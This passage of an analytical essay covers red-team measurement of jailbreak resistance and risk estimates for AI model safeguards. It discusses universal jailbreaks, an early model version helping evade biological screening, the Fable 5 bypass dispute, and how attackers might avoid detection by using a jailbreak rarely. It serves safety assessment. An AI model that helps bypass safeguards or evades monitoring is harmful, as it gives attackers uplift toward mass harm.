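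The total number of testing hours is hard to interpret without knowing how testers divided them. Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If the chance of finding one were the same in every hour, the reasoning behind the rule of three would give a 95% lower bound of about 1,000 hours on the average search time. But testers build on what they learn. If an attack takes one person 200 hours to develop, 75 people working separately for 40 hours each won't find it, while 15 people working for 200 hours each might. Developers should therefore also report the number of testers and the length of the longest campaign.

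A popular product could also face a thousand hours of attacks in one day if 1,000 users each spend an hour trying to break it.

Some testers measure the cost in money. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports tests of four models, each against 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones that combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, such as biology or cybersecurity.

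| Model | Found by random attacks | Found by expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The $14,200 is a lower limit only for this search method, and an attacker with a better one might spend less. FAR.AI calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling" because the attacks it used are already public.

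A developer can't assume that a new model will be as hard to attack as the last one. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, were less resistant to jailbreaks in early tests than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse.

Outside testers found a related problem before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests with the separate biological filters on and off. With the filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. With all safeguards on, the system refused every request throughout, so testing only the complete system would have missed the weakness in the model. SecureBio received the updated version on 6 November 2026 and delivered its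 final report a week later, four days before the public release.

### Weaknesses found after release

Fable 5 underwent thousands of hours of testing, but a dispute still arose within days of its launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities, in one case with code that showed how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, after learning of this, the US government banned foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the ban on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

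Anthropic considers the bypass minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration code. It believes the Amazon researchers got only into its safety margin, the probably harmless requests it blocks as a precaution, and did not reach harmful behaviour. The company's earlier claim concerned universal jailbreaks, so a narrow one doesn't contradict it. A narrow jailbreak would refute a claim that nobody could get past the safeguards at all, but Anthropic says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

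Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags harmless programming requests more often. The 99% figure does not measure how well the filter blocks other techniques.

People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after the launch, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic said his examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of the core safeguards. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

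Developers also change safeguards for reasons unrelated to attacks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter and later rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses. The hours testers spent on the old filter are only indirect evidence about the new one.

### What could make the estimate wrong

Attacks tend to require fewer resources over time. Davies's team broke one model in ten minutes because somebody had already published the attack. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a method exists, an attacker may need much less time than the experts who developed it.

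AI models may also reduce the cost of an attack. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to test how well AI agents break into hardened systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost per successful run of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than three months later. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

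The models in this test had their safeguards switched off and attacked a network, so these figures don't measure how much effort a jailbreak takes. But if the time needed to get past an assistant's safeguards shrank by the same factor, the four hours in the invented example would fall to about 1.6 hours. The uplift would then rise from £30 million to £83 million, well above the threshold.

Testers may also differ from real attackers. Clymer and colleagues try to make the testers stronger than novices by hiring people with experience of breaking safeguards, paying them for successes and excluding anyone with shares in the company. Testers still can't do everything a criminal might, such as using a stolen identity to open a new account, so experts have to estimate the effect of illegal methods. The class of adversaries also leaves out trained scientists and well-funded groups, so the safety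 case needs a separate argument that the assistant wouldn't help them enough to matter.

The least certain inputs can change the result more than the red team's measurements do. In the example, half of the remaining attackers gave up every 30 days. If half gave up every 15 days, the uplift would be about £2.3 million, and if half gave up every 60 days, it would be £80 million. The result varies by a factor of 34 even though the safeguards and the red team's results stay the same. It is hard to measure by experiment how long people who want to cause mass harm will keep trying.

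Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. A developer can choose a pessimistic value for every input, but the effects compound. Doubling the number of attackers, doubling the damage and halving the time needed to evade the safeguards raises the uplift in the example from £30 million to £280 million. Clymer and colleagues warn that estimates like this can raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

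Uplift also depends on what else is available. If another company already offers an equally capable assistant with no effective safeguards, attackers can use that one. The expected damage is then £160 million with or without the new assistant, so the new assistant's uplift is zero. Several companies could each use the others' products to show that their own adds no risk, even though the total risk is high. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models is a reasonable way to judge one bypass, but it doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable.

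### Keeping the claim current

Clymer and colleagues propose that developers keep testing after release, since attacks can become easier over time. Red-teamers continue to look for weaknesses and watch for jailbreaks that other people share or sell. The developer recalculates the risk and commits to acting before the risk passes the threshold, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. In their example, the developer allows itself one month to respond.

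They checked whether a month is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly appears and makes the safeguards stop working completely. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because novices need a long time to finish a project. This assumes that the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which it might if it gets a lot of publicity.

Rapid repair can also make a universal jailbreak much less useful. Suppose the developer in the earlier example detects and blocks each jailbreak within a day, after the attacker has used it for two requests. The attacker now needs 60 jailbreaks instead of one. If each takes seven hours to find, the uplift falls from £147 million to about £38 million, which is below the threshold. But if only the first jailbreak takes seven hours, and the attacker can get it working again in an hour after each repair,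 the uplift is about £122 million. The benefit of a repair therefore depends on whether it also stops similar attacks.

Fable 5 shows that a developer can repair a reported weakness quickly. Anthropic had a new filter in place less than three weeks after the suspension, although the model was offline throughout. To find further weaknesses, the company keeps customer data for 30 days and accepts reports of possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. It is also setting up a team to monitor important reports around the clock.

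Monitoring helps only if the developer notices the attack in time. An attacker who finds a jailbreak may keep it secret and use it so rarely that nothing looks suspicious. Some attacks, such as breaking into a company's network, may take hours instead of months. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question. If the developer has published the model's weights, attackers can run their own copies, and the developer can't ban them, update their filters or withdraw the model.
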